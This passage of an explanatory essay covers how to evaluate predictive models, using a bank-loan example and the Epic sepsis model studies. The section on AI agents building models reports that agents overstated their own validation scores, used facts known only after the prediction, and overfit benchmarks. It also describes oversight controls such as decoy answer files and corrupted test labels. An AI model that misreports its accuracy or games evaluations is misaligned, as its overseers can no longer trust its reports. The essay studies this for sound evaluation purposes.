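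For yes-or-no predictions, two independent candidates with 80% accuracy disagree on 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of cases. If each pair disagrees on only a share *d* of cases, the inflation is multiplied by roughly √(*d* / 0.32). If they disagree on 8% of cases, the inflation roughly halves, and the best of the 50 scores about 82% instead of 84%. This probably helps explain why Recht and colleagues found so little damage from years of tuning on one ImageNet test set.

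Scoring the selected model on an unused test set removes the inflation, because its luck on the validation cases doesn't carry over to new ones. This works only once, because if the vendor dislikes the result, changes the model and tests again, the test rows are then being used for validation.

Setting aside 300 of 1,000 borrowers leaves much less data for fitting models, and nested cross-validation is a way to avoid this. The data scientists divide the rows into five parts and set one aside. They use the other four to tune all 50 candidates and select one, then score the selected model on the part they set aside. They repeat this for each part and average the five scores. If they use five further splits for each selection, comparing the candidates takes 5 × 5 × 50 = 1,250 fits. The five selected models may be different, so the average measures the performance of the vendor's selection procedure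 rather than that of any particular model.

### Leakage

These steps don't help if information about the test outcomes has entered training, or if the table contains facts that nobody would have when making the decision. Data scientists call this leakage. Kapoor and Narayanan define it as a spurious relationship between features and label that comes from how the data were collected, sampled or prepared, and they distinguish eight types.

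| Type of leakage | In the loan example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No test set | The vendor measures error on the rows it used for fitting | Hold rows back |
| Joint preparation | It fills in missing incomes using all 1,000 rows | Split first, and learn how to fill gaps from training rows only |
| Joint feature selection | It keeps the 20 features that best track default across all 1,000 rows | Select features on training rows only |
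| Duplicates | The same loan appears in both training and test rows | Remove duplicates before splitting |
| Illegitimate features | "Reminder letters sent" helps to predict default | Keep only facts the bank has when it decides |
| Temporal leakage | The model learns from 2024 loans and the test uses 2022 loans | Test on later loans |
| Dependent rows | One borrower's two loans fall on either side of the split | Keep each borrower on one side |
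| Biased test sample | The test leaves out borrowers with disputed records | Test on the full range of cases |

Unlike earlier writers, Kapoor and Narayanan count a biased test sample as leakage because it inflates the score in the same way as other leakage.

The reminder letters are probably the hardest of these for the bank to diagnose. Every past borrower has a figure in that column, so the model does well on the held-out rows and would do well on any other rows from the vendor's records. New applicants have received no letters, so the model does worse on them, and this extra error appears in the shift gap of the error sum. The bank may then conclude that its applicants are unusual when the fault is in the vendor's table.

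Kapoor and Narayanan collected 22 reviews that had found leakage in 294 papers across 17 fields. By May 2024, their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. One review of studies that predict court decisions found pitfalls in 156 of 171 papers, and one in medicine found them in 3 of 15. The totals can't be used to estimate how common leakage is, because the list only includes reviews that found errors. They are also probably too low, since most of the reviewers read the papers without checking the code.

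*Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022), a preprint by Kapoor and Narayanan, reanalyses predictions of civil war, including those in a 2016 paper by Muchlinski and colleagues. Muchlinski and colleagues had reported that a random forest, which averages many decision trees, predicted outbreaks with an AUROC of 0.94. Three logistic regression models scored between 0.69 and 0.90. After Kapoor and Narayanan's correction, the random forest scored 0.64 and the best logistic model scored 0.68.

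The fault was in how the researchers had filled gaps in the data. More than 95% of the values in the test set were missing, and 70 of the 90 features were missing for every test row. The researchers filled the gaps in the training and test rows together, estimating each missing value from the other columns, including the label. If a test row recorded a war, the method filled its gaps with values typical of wars in the training data. The random forest had learned to associate those values with war, so its test predictions were based on values that had been estimated using the correct answers.

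A simulation in the preprint shows the same thing with a single feature. Kapoor and Narayanan deleted more and more of the feature's values and filled the gaps by the faulty method. The measured accuracy rose, although it should have fallen because deleting data removes information.

Two later papers repeated the error by reusing the filled-in data. One was by Wang, who had published a critique of the original without noticing the problem. Wang used nested cross-validation, which gave the random forest an AUROC of 0.92. Filling the gaps separately for training and test rows lowered it to 0.78. Nested cross-validation corrects for choosing among candidate models, but it can't remove information about the test outcomes that is already in the filled-in values.

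Kapoor and Narayanan checked 12 papers with available code and data and found leakage in four, the only four that claimed complex models were better than logistic regression. In three of them the advantage disappeared after correction, and in the fourth it shrank from 0.14 to 0.01.

Kapoor and Narayanan propose that researchers fill in a "model info sheet" of 21 questions, which asks them, for instance, to argue why each feature is legitimate. A bank could demand one from its vendor. But Kapoor and Narayanan concede that nobody can verify the answers without the code and data, which vendors often don't share. The usual advice for commercial models is to run a small trial in real use, but with loans the bank would have to wait a year for the labels.

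### Models that tie on the test

Even a clean test may not be enough to choose between models. D'Amour and colleagues call a modelling procedure underspecified if it could return many models with about the same held-out error. These models may behave quite differently on cases unlike the training data.

The simplest example from D'Amour and colleagues is an epidemic. Let β be the number of people each patient infects per day at the start, and D the number of days a patient stays infectious. Infections initially grow at a rate of β − 1/D per day, and early case counts can determine only that rate. A rate of 0.2 fits both β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2. In the first case, each patient infects three others and about 30% of the population is ill at the peak. In the second, each infects 1.4 others and the peak is below 5%. These numbers are invented, but D'Amour and colleagues also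 found in a simulation that models fitting the early data identically predicted very different peaks. They suggest using outside knowledge, such as how long patients stay infectious, to choose between such models.

They found the same problem in models meant for real use. They trained ten versions of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, changing only the random starting point of the last stage of training. The versions' AUROC varied more on a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. Two versions with nearly identical calibration on the four familiar cameras had clearly different calibration on the new one. For a model that classifies skin conditions, accuracy on one skin type varied between versions more than chance would explain, though they call that result exploratory.

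Simple models have this problem too. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear models that predict eye pressure from genes, each using different representatives from groups of almost interchangeable genetic variants. All did about equally well on British test data. A model's performance on that data was only weakly related to its performance on people outside the British group, with a rank correlation of 0.135.

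A loan table probably contains many such near-duplicates. If income and rent rise together among the vendor's borrowers, one candidate model may rely mostly on income and another mostly on rent, yet both may have the same test error. They will disagree once the bank lends in a city where people on modest incomes pay high rents. Further tests on the vendor's borrowers won't show which model is better, so the bank needs cases from elsewhere.

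### What this means for an applicant

Two candidate models that are each wrong about 7% of applicants might agree about everyone or disagree about as many as 14%. If they disagree about 6%, 60 of every 1,000 applicants would get the opposite recommendation from the other model. Researchers call this disagreement between equally accurate models predictive multiplicity. The vendor may have picked one of the two because of a random seed, and an applicant cannot find this out.

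The bank has to draw a line somewhere, and I think many of these 60 are borderline cases whom any method would treat somewhat arbitrarily. But the model makes the same arbitrary decision each time the applicant applies with the same details, at every bank that bought it. The bank will also give the applicant's risk as the reason for the refusal, when an equally accurate model would have rated the same person safe.

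The vendor can find most of these applicants with little effort by refitting the model with, say, ten seeds and listing everyone whose recommendation changes. The bank could send those cases to an officer without a recommendation, or ask the vendor to average the ten models so that the recommendation doesn't depend on a single seed. The vendor can also use other criteria to choose among tied models. Some of the skin models treated different skin types more evenly than others did, and choosing one of those would have reduced overall accuracy little, if at all.

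### Different teams with the same data

Changing the seed makes much less difference than giving the data to another team of data scientists, who would also fill in missing incomes differently, exclude different borrowers and try other types of model. In a 2018 experiment described in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026), Silberzahn and colleagues gave 29 research teams the same football data and asked whether referees were more likely to show red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found statistically significant evidence of bias and nine did not. Bertran and colleagues attribute such differences to an accumulation of reasonable decisions rather than to mistakes or lack of expertise.

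The 20-to-9 split may exaggerate the disagreement, because two teams with nearly equal estimates can fall on either side of the cut-off for significance. The teams were also explaining past events, so they had no held-out test to check who was right. The vendor has such a test and can use it to detect a poor model, but not to settle choices that affect both training and test rows, such as which borrowers to exclude.

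### When AI agents build the model

AI agents can now do all of this work, from reading the data and writing the code to fitting the candidates and reporting a score. This makes it easy to repeat a project many times and see how much the results vary.

Bencsik, Velkey and Udvarnoki (2026), in *LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data*, gave four Claude models ten prompts, with five runs of each combination. The agents had to predict how financial instruments would rank by their return over the next 20 trading days. On seven of the ten prompts, the choice of Claude model explained less than half of the variation between runs. Even when the prompt specified everything except the features, the choice of Claude model explained only 18%. Giving the agents more freedom didn't steadily increase the variation, perhaps because they tended to make the same choices. Five of the prompts left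 the type of predictive model open, and 99 of the 100 runs on those prompts used gradient-boosted trees or a combination of them.

The agents' reports of their own accuracy were less dependable. In 39 of the 162 runs where the agent reported a validation score, the reported correlation was more than 0.2 above what its model later achieved. Typical achieved scores were only a little over 0.1. Sonnet 5.5 made 18 of these overestimates, Haiku 4.5 made 16, Opus 5.5 made five and Fable 5.1 made none.

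Most of the overstated scores came from dependent rows. The 20-day returns for two neighbouring days share 19 days, so a randomly chosen validation day has near-copies of itself in the training data. Of the 28 runs that validated on random days, 26 overstated their score by more than 0.2. Several Opus and Fable agents noticed the problem and chose a different split. When the prompt required blocks of days with a gap between them, no run overstated its score by more than 0.05.

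The firm that runs the platform carried out this study on a single dataset with disguised column names. An agent can't judge whether a column is legitimate to use without knowing what the column means, so the study tests only some types of leakage.

*LeakBench* (Bao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents use illegitimate features. The agents predict which patients will die in hospital, and the records they are given include facts from after the moment of prediction, such as the length of the stay. When the prompt set no limit, two current models, DeepSeek Flash and GPT-6 Astra, used such facts in all ten of their runs. With an explicit rule to use only what is known at admission, neither did so in any of ten runs. A run with Claude Fable 5.1 didn't use them in either condition. Older models broke the explicit rule more often. In August 2026, DeepSeek-chat broke it in nine of ten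 runs and GPT-4o in four.

A simple program that adds whichever feature most improves the score also chose the leaking features, so the fault comes from rewarding the score alone and doesn't require a language model. The leak was hard to see in AUROC, the usual measure, which barely changed. Another measure, which is more sensitive when the outcome is rare, rose in one example from 0.27 to 0.45. Bao and colleagues have not yet had independent experts check their rules, and they did only ten runs per condition.

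Agents also overfit their validation data. In *MLE-bench*, a collection of 75 past data science competitions, agents earn medals based on how they compare with the human entrants. According to *AIRA_2* (2026), picking each agent's final entry by its test score instead of its validation score raised the medal rate by 9 to 13 percentage points. Some of that gain must be luck on the test cases, so it overstates how much a better selection method could achieve. *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* (2026) reports that some agents can consult collections of past solutions that include winning entries for the task they are attempting, which can also make benchmark results too high.

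### What the supervising human still controls

An AI analyst's conclusions depend heavily on its prompt. Bertran and colleagues ran AI analysts almost 5,000 times on three datasets, including the football data, and varied the instructions. The share of runs supporting the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between the most sceptical prompt and one that openly encouraged searching for a positive result. Describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible had a modest effect. An AI auditor rejected a third of all runs, and more than half of those with prompts that sought confirmation, but excluding the rejected runs narrowed the gap without closing it.

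The evidence on milder steering is mixed. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) reports that agents given opposing beliefs often reached opposing conclusions in four domains. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) found that an anti-immigration prompt changed the methods that Claude Code and Codex chose, but not their overall estimates or verdicts. That study used only one question, about immigration and social policy, so it is weaker evidence about other subjects. A data scientist's instruction to "get the error below 8%" is closer to the prompts that encouraged hunting, which had the large effect, than to this milder steering.

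The human can also decide how many times to run the agent. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) found that results differed even with identical settings, and recommends many runs with models from at least two providers. Repeating one model provides less information than the number of runs suggests. Bencsik and colleagues cite a study in which ten agents built on the same language model were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters.

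Restricting the agent's access to data is the firmest control, because it doesn't depend on the agent following instructions. The vendor can keep the test labels on a machine the agent can't reach and remove every column that the bank won't have when it makes a decision. Bencsik and colleagues blocked access to files outside the agent's workspace and left a decoy file of false answers where a searching agent would find it. No run's predictions matched the decoy better than chance. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) proposes randomly corrupting a known share of the test labels. If 10% are wrong, a model built without access to these labels can't be expected to score above 90%, so a clearly higher score suggests the agent has seen them.

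The vendor should also keep a log of every candidate the agent tried. An agent can fit 1,000 models overnight and report only the best one, and nobody can estimate how much of that model's validation score is luck without knowing how many candidates were tried.

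## Testing the model before people rely on it

A vendor that keeps its test rows separate from the data used to build the model can report an accurate error rate, but only for borrowers like those in its own table. The bank needs to know how accurate the model will be for next year's applicants, using whatever data its branches enter into its systems. Testers can estimate this more closely by changing where the test cases come from.

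| Test | Source of the cases | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random hold-out | Rows set aside at random from the builder's table | Error on more cases of the same kind | Faults that run through the whole table |
| Later period | The same organisation, after the training data end | Whether the model copes with newer cases | Whether it works for anyone else |
| Other site | An organisation that supplied no training data | Whether the model carries over to other people and other record-keeping | How it will do at the next site |
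| Silent running | Live cases, with the scores hidden from staff | Whether the inputs arrive in time, and how many alerts there would be | What staff would do with the scores |

Much of the evidence on these tests comes from models that predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Hundreds of US hospitals use such models. A hospital usually learns within days whether a patient had sepsis, while the bank must wait a year to see who defaults.

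*Derivation and Validation of Predictive Models for Early Pediatric Sepsis* (2025) describes models built on children's hospital records from January 2016 to February 2020 and tested on records from 2021 and 2022. Testing on a later period is harder for a model than testing on a random hold-out, but record-keeping habits that persist at the same hospitals can still make the model look better than it is.

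Silent running also prevents visible scores from changing the cases they are tested on. Some definitions of sepsis count only patients for whom a doctor ordered both antibiotics and a culture, a laboratory test for microbes. An alert that prompts a worried doctor to order both can help turn a false alarm into a recorded case of sepsis. At the bank, visible scores lead to refusals, and the refused cases get no label.

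### Ranking, calibration and usefulness at a threshold

The AUROC measures only how well a model ranks cases. Suppose the vendor's model gives every applicant half their real chance of default. The order of the applicants stays the same, so the AUROC does too, but the bank's 20% threshold now lets through people with a 39% chance of defaulting. A calibration check would reveal the fault, because about 20% of the applicants scored at 10% would default.

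Hooker, Rossom and colleagues (2026) tested an opioid risk score from Epic Systems, a large US supplier of hospital record software. The model ranked patients well, with an AUROC of 0.815, but it underestimated the risk of those who went on to have the outcome. It also had very low sensitivity across three health systems.

Sensitivity is the share of cases with the outcome that a model flags at a given threshold. Specificity is the share of cases without the outcome that it leaves unflagged. Neither figure gives the chance that a flagged person has the outcome, which is the positive predictive value (PPV). That also depends on prevalence, the share of all cases that have the outcome:

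PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)).

The table applies this to a model with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, used on 10,000 cases.

| Prevalence | Correct flags | False flags | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,600 | 800 | 67% |
| 7% | 560 | 930 | 38% |
| 2% | 160 | 980 | 14% |
| 0.3% | 24 | 997 | 2% |

The model discriminates equally well in every row. As the outcome gets rarer, there are fewer cases for the model to find and slightly more people it could flag by mistake.

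The bottom row is realistic. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) reports sepsis in about 0.3% of visits to two children's emergency departments. The model also performed worse there than its vendor had reported. *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* (2016) describes an older emergency-department model with an AUROC of 0.953. At its alert threshold, that model caught 76.4% of cases and flagged 4.7% of other patients, but only 5.8% of its alerts were correct. By the formula above, those figures imply about four cases in every 1,000 visits.

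### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic released its sepsis model in 2018. The model used a form of logistic regression to score each patient's risk repeatedly during a hospital stay. Epic had built it from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. The company reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, and hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

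In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and others at the University of Michigan published a test of Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the university's medical centre. The model's AUROC was 0.63, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, it raised alerts in 18% of hospitalisations but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis, a sensitivity of 33%. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so staff would have had to evaluate eight patients to find one case, even if they responded only to each patient's first alert. People who get that many false alarms may stop responding.

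Epic disputed the findings in a statement quoted by Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company argued that the researchers had skipped the tuning a hospital should do first and had chosen a low threshold suited to a rapid-response team that wants to assess many patients. A higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms but missed even more cases. The choice of threshold can't explain the AUROC of 0.63, because the AUROC covers all thresholds. Epic also said the model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed, but they were only 7% of the patients with sepsis.

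The label explains more of the gap. Epic had counted cases that hospitals billed as sepsis and dated onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used criteria closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and excluded scores generated after a clinician had intervened. Singh said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and the two sides differed over the definition and timing of sepsis. A later study by Cull and colleagues supports this reading. They defined sepsis by diagnosis codes and measured an AUROC of 0.83, at the top of Epic's range, as Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) note in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. A hospital that copies the vendor's definition may therefore reproduce the vendor's figure without learning whether the model finds the patients the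 hospital cares about.

Another Michigan study, described in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024), directly measured the effect of timing, using scores the model had already given to 77,000 hospitalised adults. With scores from the whole hospital stay, the model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 87% of the time. This fell to 62% with only the scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53%, hardly better than guessing, with only those from before anyone had ordered a blood culture.

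The researchers suspect that some of the model's inputs reflect a doctor's existing suspicion. Antibiotics were among those inputs, and sepsis is easy to predict in a patient who is already getting them because a doctor suspects it. The number of reminder letters in the vendor's loan table has the same problem.

### Many hospitals and a second version

Researchers at Northwell Health, a New York hospital group, have since pooled outside tests of Epic's prediction tools in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*. The review covers 22 studies, 34 sites and 2.3 million patients across all the tools, according to TechTarget's article *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*. The review's sepsis result comes from three studies with a combined cohort of 922,754. The pooled AUROC is 0.65, and its confidence interval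 of 0.61 to 0.70 is entirely below Epic's range.

The review's heterogeneity index for sepsis was 99.7%, which means that chance explains almost none of the variation between results. Samples this large push the index close to 100% even when the differences are modest, so it doesn't show how much the hospitals' results differed. It still makes 0.65 a doubtful forecast for any one hospital. One of the pooled studies compared nine hospitals and found that the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

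Epic told TechTarget that the pooled studies had mostly tested its first-generation models, which is a fair objection. In 2022 the company released a second version of the sepsis model, which uses gradient-boosted trees and which a hospital can refit to its own patients. But more than 100 organisations still used the first version in August 2025, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the second, according to Epic's own figures in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026).

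Three evaluations of the second version appeared in 2026. The third is Tuttle, Maas and colleagues' *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. All three report a positive predictive value (PPV) at a threshold that catches about 60% of cases.

| Evaluation | Encounters | Refitted to local patients | Scores visible to staff | AUROC per patient | PPV |
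|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues, four health systems | 227,091 | Yes | Yes | 0.82 to 0.92 | 13% to 26% |
| Dutta and colleagues, Mass General Brigham | 198,494 | Yes | No | 0.89 | 20% |
| Tuttle and colleagues, Tufts Medicine | 31,951 | No | No | 0.86 | 14.5% |

The second version is clearly better. Wong and colleagues ran both versions on the same patients, and the original's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 and its PPV from 7% to 14%. The second version's alerts were live, so they may have influenced which patients doctors tested and treated, and therefore which patients were recorded as having sepsis. This probably didn't distort the results much, since the rate of recorded sepsis stayed close to its earlier level at all four systems.

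Even with a good AUROC, each hospital still had to choose its own threshold and check its PPV. The threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so Michigan would have missed many more cases with Emory's threshold. MetroHealth in Cleveland had the best AUROC, 0.92, but a lower PPV than Oregon Health & Science University, whose AUROC was 0.85. Among the patients analysed, 1.8% had sepsis at MetroHealth and 6.4% in Oregon. With Oregon's sepsis rate and the same sensitivity and specificity, MetroHealth's PPV would have been about 50% instead of 20%.

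Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour of care if no blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues' figures exclude patients who met the sepsis criteria before then. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, but a hospital that reads only the AUROC would not learn that the model has no reliable score for them.

Dutta and colleagues showed how much a model's measured performance depends on the label by comparing one set of scores with three official definitions of sepsis. The AUROC was 0.94 under Medicare's quality-reporting definition, 0.89 under the definition used to train the model, and 0.85 under the CDC's surveillance definition. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model in 2 county emergency departments* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) reports that earlier studies of emergency-department alerts found sensitivities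 from 10% to 100%, and differences in how sepsis was defined must be part of the reason.

The timing problem is smaller in the second version. When Wong and colleagues used scores from before any sign that clinicians suspected sepsis, the AUROC fell by only one to three points. Dutta and colleagues also concluded that there was no significant loss. But when they kept only scores from before the first order for lactic acid, a blood test that doctors use when they suspect sepsis, the AUROC under the training definition fell from 0.89 to 0.75, which fits their conclusion poorly.

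Calibration remained weak. Dutta and colleagues estimated that predicted risk differed from observed risk by an average of 5 to 7 percentage points, which is more than the prevalence of sepsis itself (at most 2.9%). They also found no threshold at which more than half of the flagged patients had sepsis.

Tuttle and colleagues found another reason to be careful with the headline AUROC. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes, but most studies reduce each hospital stay to one number. When Tuttle and colleagues did this, they used the highest score in the eight hours before onset for patients who developed sepsis, which ignores earlier false alarms. For everyone else, they used the highest score of the whole stay. Those stays are usually much shorter (a median of 4.7 hours, against 6.8 days for patients with sepsis), which leaves less time for a false alarm.

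They then checked, hour by hour, whether a patient's recent scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours. The average AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.62, and false alerts per correct alert rose from 6 to 24. When Wong and colleagues assessed individual scores over a 12-hour window, they saw a smaller drop, to between 0.75 and 0.85. Both ways of counting are valid, but the per-patient figure suits a hospital that wants a daily watchlist, while the per-score figure is closer to what a nurse experiences on a shift.

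### Why Sepsis Watch did better elsewhere

Duke Health built Sepsis Watch, a deep-learning model, for its own emergency department. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (2020) listed its performance in other settings as an open question. Valan, Prakash and colleagues tested it on 205,005 emergency department encounters at Summa Health, a community health system, in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation of a sepsis machine learning model* (2025). Its AUROC was between 0.906 and 0.960 at the four sites.

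Much of the gap between Duke's result and the 0.63 for Epic's first model probably comes from which patients were tested, though Duke may also have built a better model. Most people who visit an emergency department go home the same day, and ranking a sprained ankle below pneumonia is easy but still raises a model's AUROC. At Mass General Brigham, where 68% of the encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission, Epic's second version had an AUROC of 0.89 over all patients but 0.75 among those admitted through the emergency department. The 2021 Michigan test covered only hospitalised patients, so it didn't include these easy comparisons.

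A study by Currey and Tarabichi, whose results Dutta and colleagues summarise, indicates roughly how large this effect is. In the emergency department of a hospital serving mainly poorer patients, the first version of Epic's model had an AUROC of 0.77 and the second had 0.90. On these figures, moving to emergency patients would close about half of the gap between 0.63 and the AUROC at the weakest Sepsis Watch site, and the newer model would close nearly all the rest. This split is rough because the hospitals and the definitions of sepsis also differed.

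The two products look closer still on the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average PPV across all thresholds. Sepsis Watch scored 0.177 to 0.252 at Summa, and Epic's second version scored 0.24 at Mass General Brigham. Wong and colleagues nevertheless consider Epic's AUROC generally lower than that reported for Sepsis Watch. Researchers from Duke took part in the Summa test, so it was less independent than the Michigan tests of Epic's model. A hospital would have to run both models silently on the same patients to find out which is better.

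### A test plan for the bank

The bank can apply these lessons before it signs the contract by testing the model on its own past loans. It should start with every loan it granted during one recent year, early enough that even the newest loan has a full year of repayment history. Each loan's row should hold the facts as they stood on the day of the application. The vendor either supplies a frozen copy of the model or scores a file that contains no outcomes, so that it can't tune the model to them. If the vendor's own table ends before that year, the bank is testing the model on both a different site and a later period. The test takes weeks rather than a year because the outcomes already exist.

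The bank should test the model with at least two labels, such as "90 days behind within a year" and "lost money after collection". If the model does well on one and badly on the other, there is a problem with the labels that the AUROC for a single label would not show. The test covers only approved applicants, so the bank should add any applicants it approved at random, or calculate bounds for those it refused.

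The precision of the test depends more on the number of defaults in the data than on the number of loans. If the model catches about 60% of defaults, the bank needs 0.6 × 0.4 × (1.96 / 0.05)², or about 370 defaults, to measure that rate to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. If 8% of borrowers default, that means roughly 4,600 loans. The vendor's test set of 300 borrowers contained 24 defaults, which gives a margin of 20 percentage points either way. With 370 defaults, the bank can also measure the ratio of actual to predicted defaults to within about 10%.

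To estimate sensitivity within 10 percentage points for a subgroup, the bank needs about 92 defaults, or 1,150 loans, from that subgroup. It should check self-employed applicants, people with short credit histories, cash payers, regions that the vendor's data did not cover, and any legally protected groups whose membership it may lawfully record. At Tufts, the sepsis model flagged 12% of all patients without sepsis but 32% of those over 69. Small subgroups can give meaningless results. Dutta and colleagues list an AUROC of 0.04 for obstetric admissions, with a confidence interval of 0.03 to 0.05, based on a single case of sepsis. The bank should merge groups that small or report only their raw counts.

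For about three months, the bank should also run the model on live applications while officers decide as they do now, without seeing its scores. The bank stores each live score and later recalculates it from the archived record. If the two scores often differ, the archive contains facts that arrived after the decision, and the model's result on past loans is probably too good. The bank also learns from this trial how many applications the model would flag each week and how often an input is missing.

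To judge whether the model is useful, the bank has to weigh missed defaulters against good borrowers refused. A threshold of 20% implies that one default costs as much as four good loans earn, because at that risk the expected loss and gain cancel out. Suppose the test covers 5,000 loans, of which 400 defaulted, and the model flags 240 of the defaulters and 690 of the 4,600 good borrowers. Refusing everyone flagged would be worth as much as avoiding 240 − 690/4 = 67.5 defaults. Statisticians call this figure, divided by the number of cases, the net benefit. If the bank's simple scoring formula flags 220 defaulters and 640 good borrowers, it is worth 60 avoided defaults. The model is then ahead by 7.5 defaults in 5,000 loans, a difference that chance could easily produce if the two methods disagree about even 60 of the defaulters.

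Before it sees any results, the bank should write down what would stop the purchase, because the argument over Epic's model showed how easily each side can defend its own threshold and definition afterwards. It should reject the model if fewer than 20% of the flagged borrowers defaulted, because refusing them would then cost more than it saved. It should also reject the model if its improvement over the formula is too small to cover the licence fee or to distinguish from chance, if the good result depends on information that was not available until after the decision, or if the vendor refuses the test.

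The bank needn't reject a model just because it is poorly calibrated. If the model ranks applicants well but 50% more borrowers default than it predicts, the vendor can rescale the scores, and the bank can test the new version on loans not used in the rescaling. The bank may also be able to work around a failure in one subgroup. If only 11% of flagged self-employed borrowers defaulted, the bank could buy the model but keep using the simple formula for self-employed applicants, if the contract and software allow it.

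## How the data met in use differ from the training data

In the loan example, the model misjudges 8% of people like the vendor's past borrowers and 14% of the bank's applicants. The bank can measure this six-point shift gap by trying the model on its own loans, but the trial won't show the cause, and the right fix depends on the cause. The bank may have more applicants of a kind the model has always judged badly, or its applicants may closely resemble the vendor's borrowers but repay less often.

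### Which part of the distribution changes

Let x stand for an applicant's features and y for the label, default or no default. The training distribution P assigns a probability to every combination of the two, and there are two ways to split it:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x) = P(y) × P(x | y)

Here P(x) is the mix of applicants, and P(y | x) is the risk of default for someone with features x. P(y) is the overall default rate, or base rate, and P(x | y) is the distribution of features among defaulters and among non-defaulters. The use distribution Q splits the same way, and researchers name a shift after the part that differs between P and Q.

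| Type | What changes | What stays the same | Loan example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The mix of applicants | The risk for someone with given features | The bank serves more self-employed people than the vendor's lenders did |
| Label shift | The base rate | What defaulters and non-defaulters look like | A rival lender gets better at spotting bad risks, and the people it turns away apply to the bank |
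| Concept shift | The risk for someone with given features | Possibly the mix of applicants | Interest rates rise, and people with the same income and debts default more often |

Real shifts often combine these types, and the sepsis models' uneven results across hospitals probably reflect such a combination. The types also overlap. If the base rate of default doubles while the distribution of defaulters' features stays the same, the risk for someone with given features also rises. Label shift therefore changes P(y | x) too, but by a known formula.

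*General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) points out that the definition of concept shift fails when the training data and the data met in use don't cover the same cases. If the vendor never had a borrower who delivers food for an app, P contains no default rate to compare with the bank's rate for such borrowers. The paper proposes a definition based on optimal transport, which pairs cases in one dataset with similar cases in the other.

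### When the mix of applicants changes

Suppose 80% of the vendor's borrowers are salaried and 20% are self-employed, and the model is wrong about 5% of the salaried and 20% of the self-employed. Its overall error is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 20% = 8%. At the bank, 40% of applicants are salaried and 60% are self-employed, so the error is 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 20% = 14%. The model's error rate within each group is the same at the bank, but the overall error is higher because the share of self-employed people is three times as large.

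The vendor can calculate the 14% error from its own test cases, without any outcomes from the bank. It weights each case by the group's share in use divided by its share in training, a method called importance weighting. The weight is 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5 for a salaried borrower and 0.6 / 0.2 = 3 for a self-employed one. The weighted error is 0.8 × 0.5 × 5% + 0.2 × 3 × 20% = 14%.

Weighting makes the estimate less precise, because a few cases count for a lot. A common rule estimates the effective number of cases as the square of the summed weights, divided by the sum of the squared weights. For the 1,000 test cases, the weights add up to 800 × 0.5 + 200 × 3 = 1,000, and their squares to 800 × 0.25 + 200 × 9 = 2,000, so the effective number is about 1,000² / 2,000 = 500. The rule applies when errors vary equally in both groups, but here they vary more among the self-employed, who have the large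 weight, so the real figure is nearer 400.

The vendor's actual test set has only 300 rows. If 60 of those borrowers are self-employed, the weighted estimate is 14%, plus or minus 6 percentage points. If only 2% of the vendor's borrowers had been self-employed, each would need a weight of 30, and an estimate from 1,000 weighted test cases would be about as precise as one from 55 unweighted cases. If none had been self-employed, there would be no cases to weight.

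When the table has dozens of features, there are too many groups to count by hand, so data scientists usually train a second model to tell the two sources apart. Suppose they pool 1,000 of the vendor's rows with 1,000 of the bank's applications. The pool contains 200 self-employed people from the vendor and 600 from the bank, so a good classifier gives a self-employed person a 75% chance of coming from the bank. The odds are 75 to 25, which gives the weight of 3.

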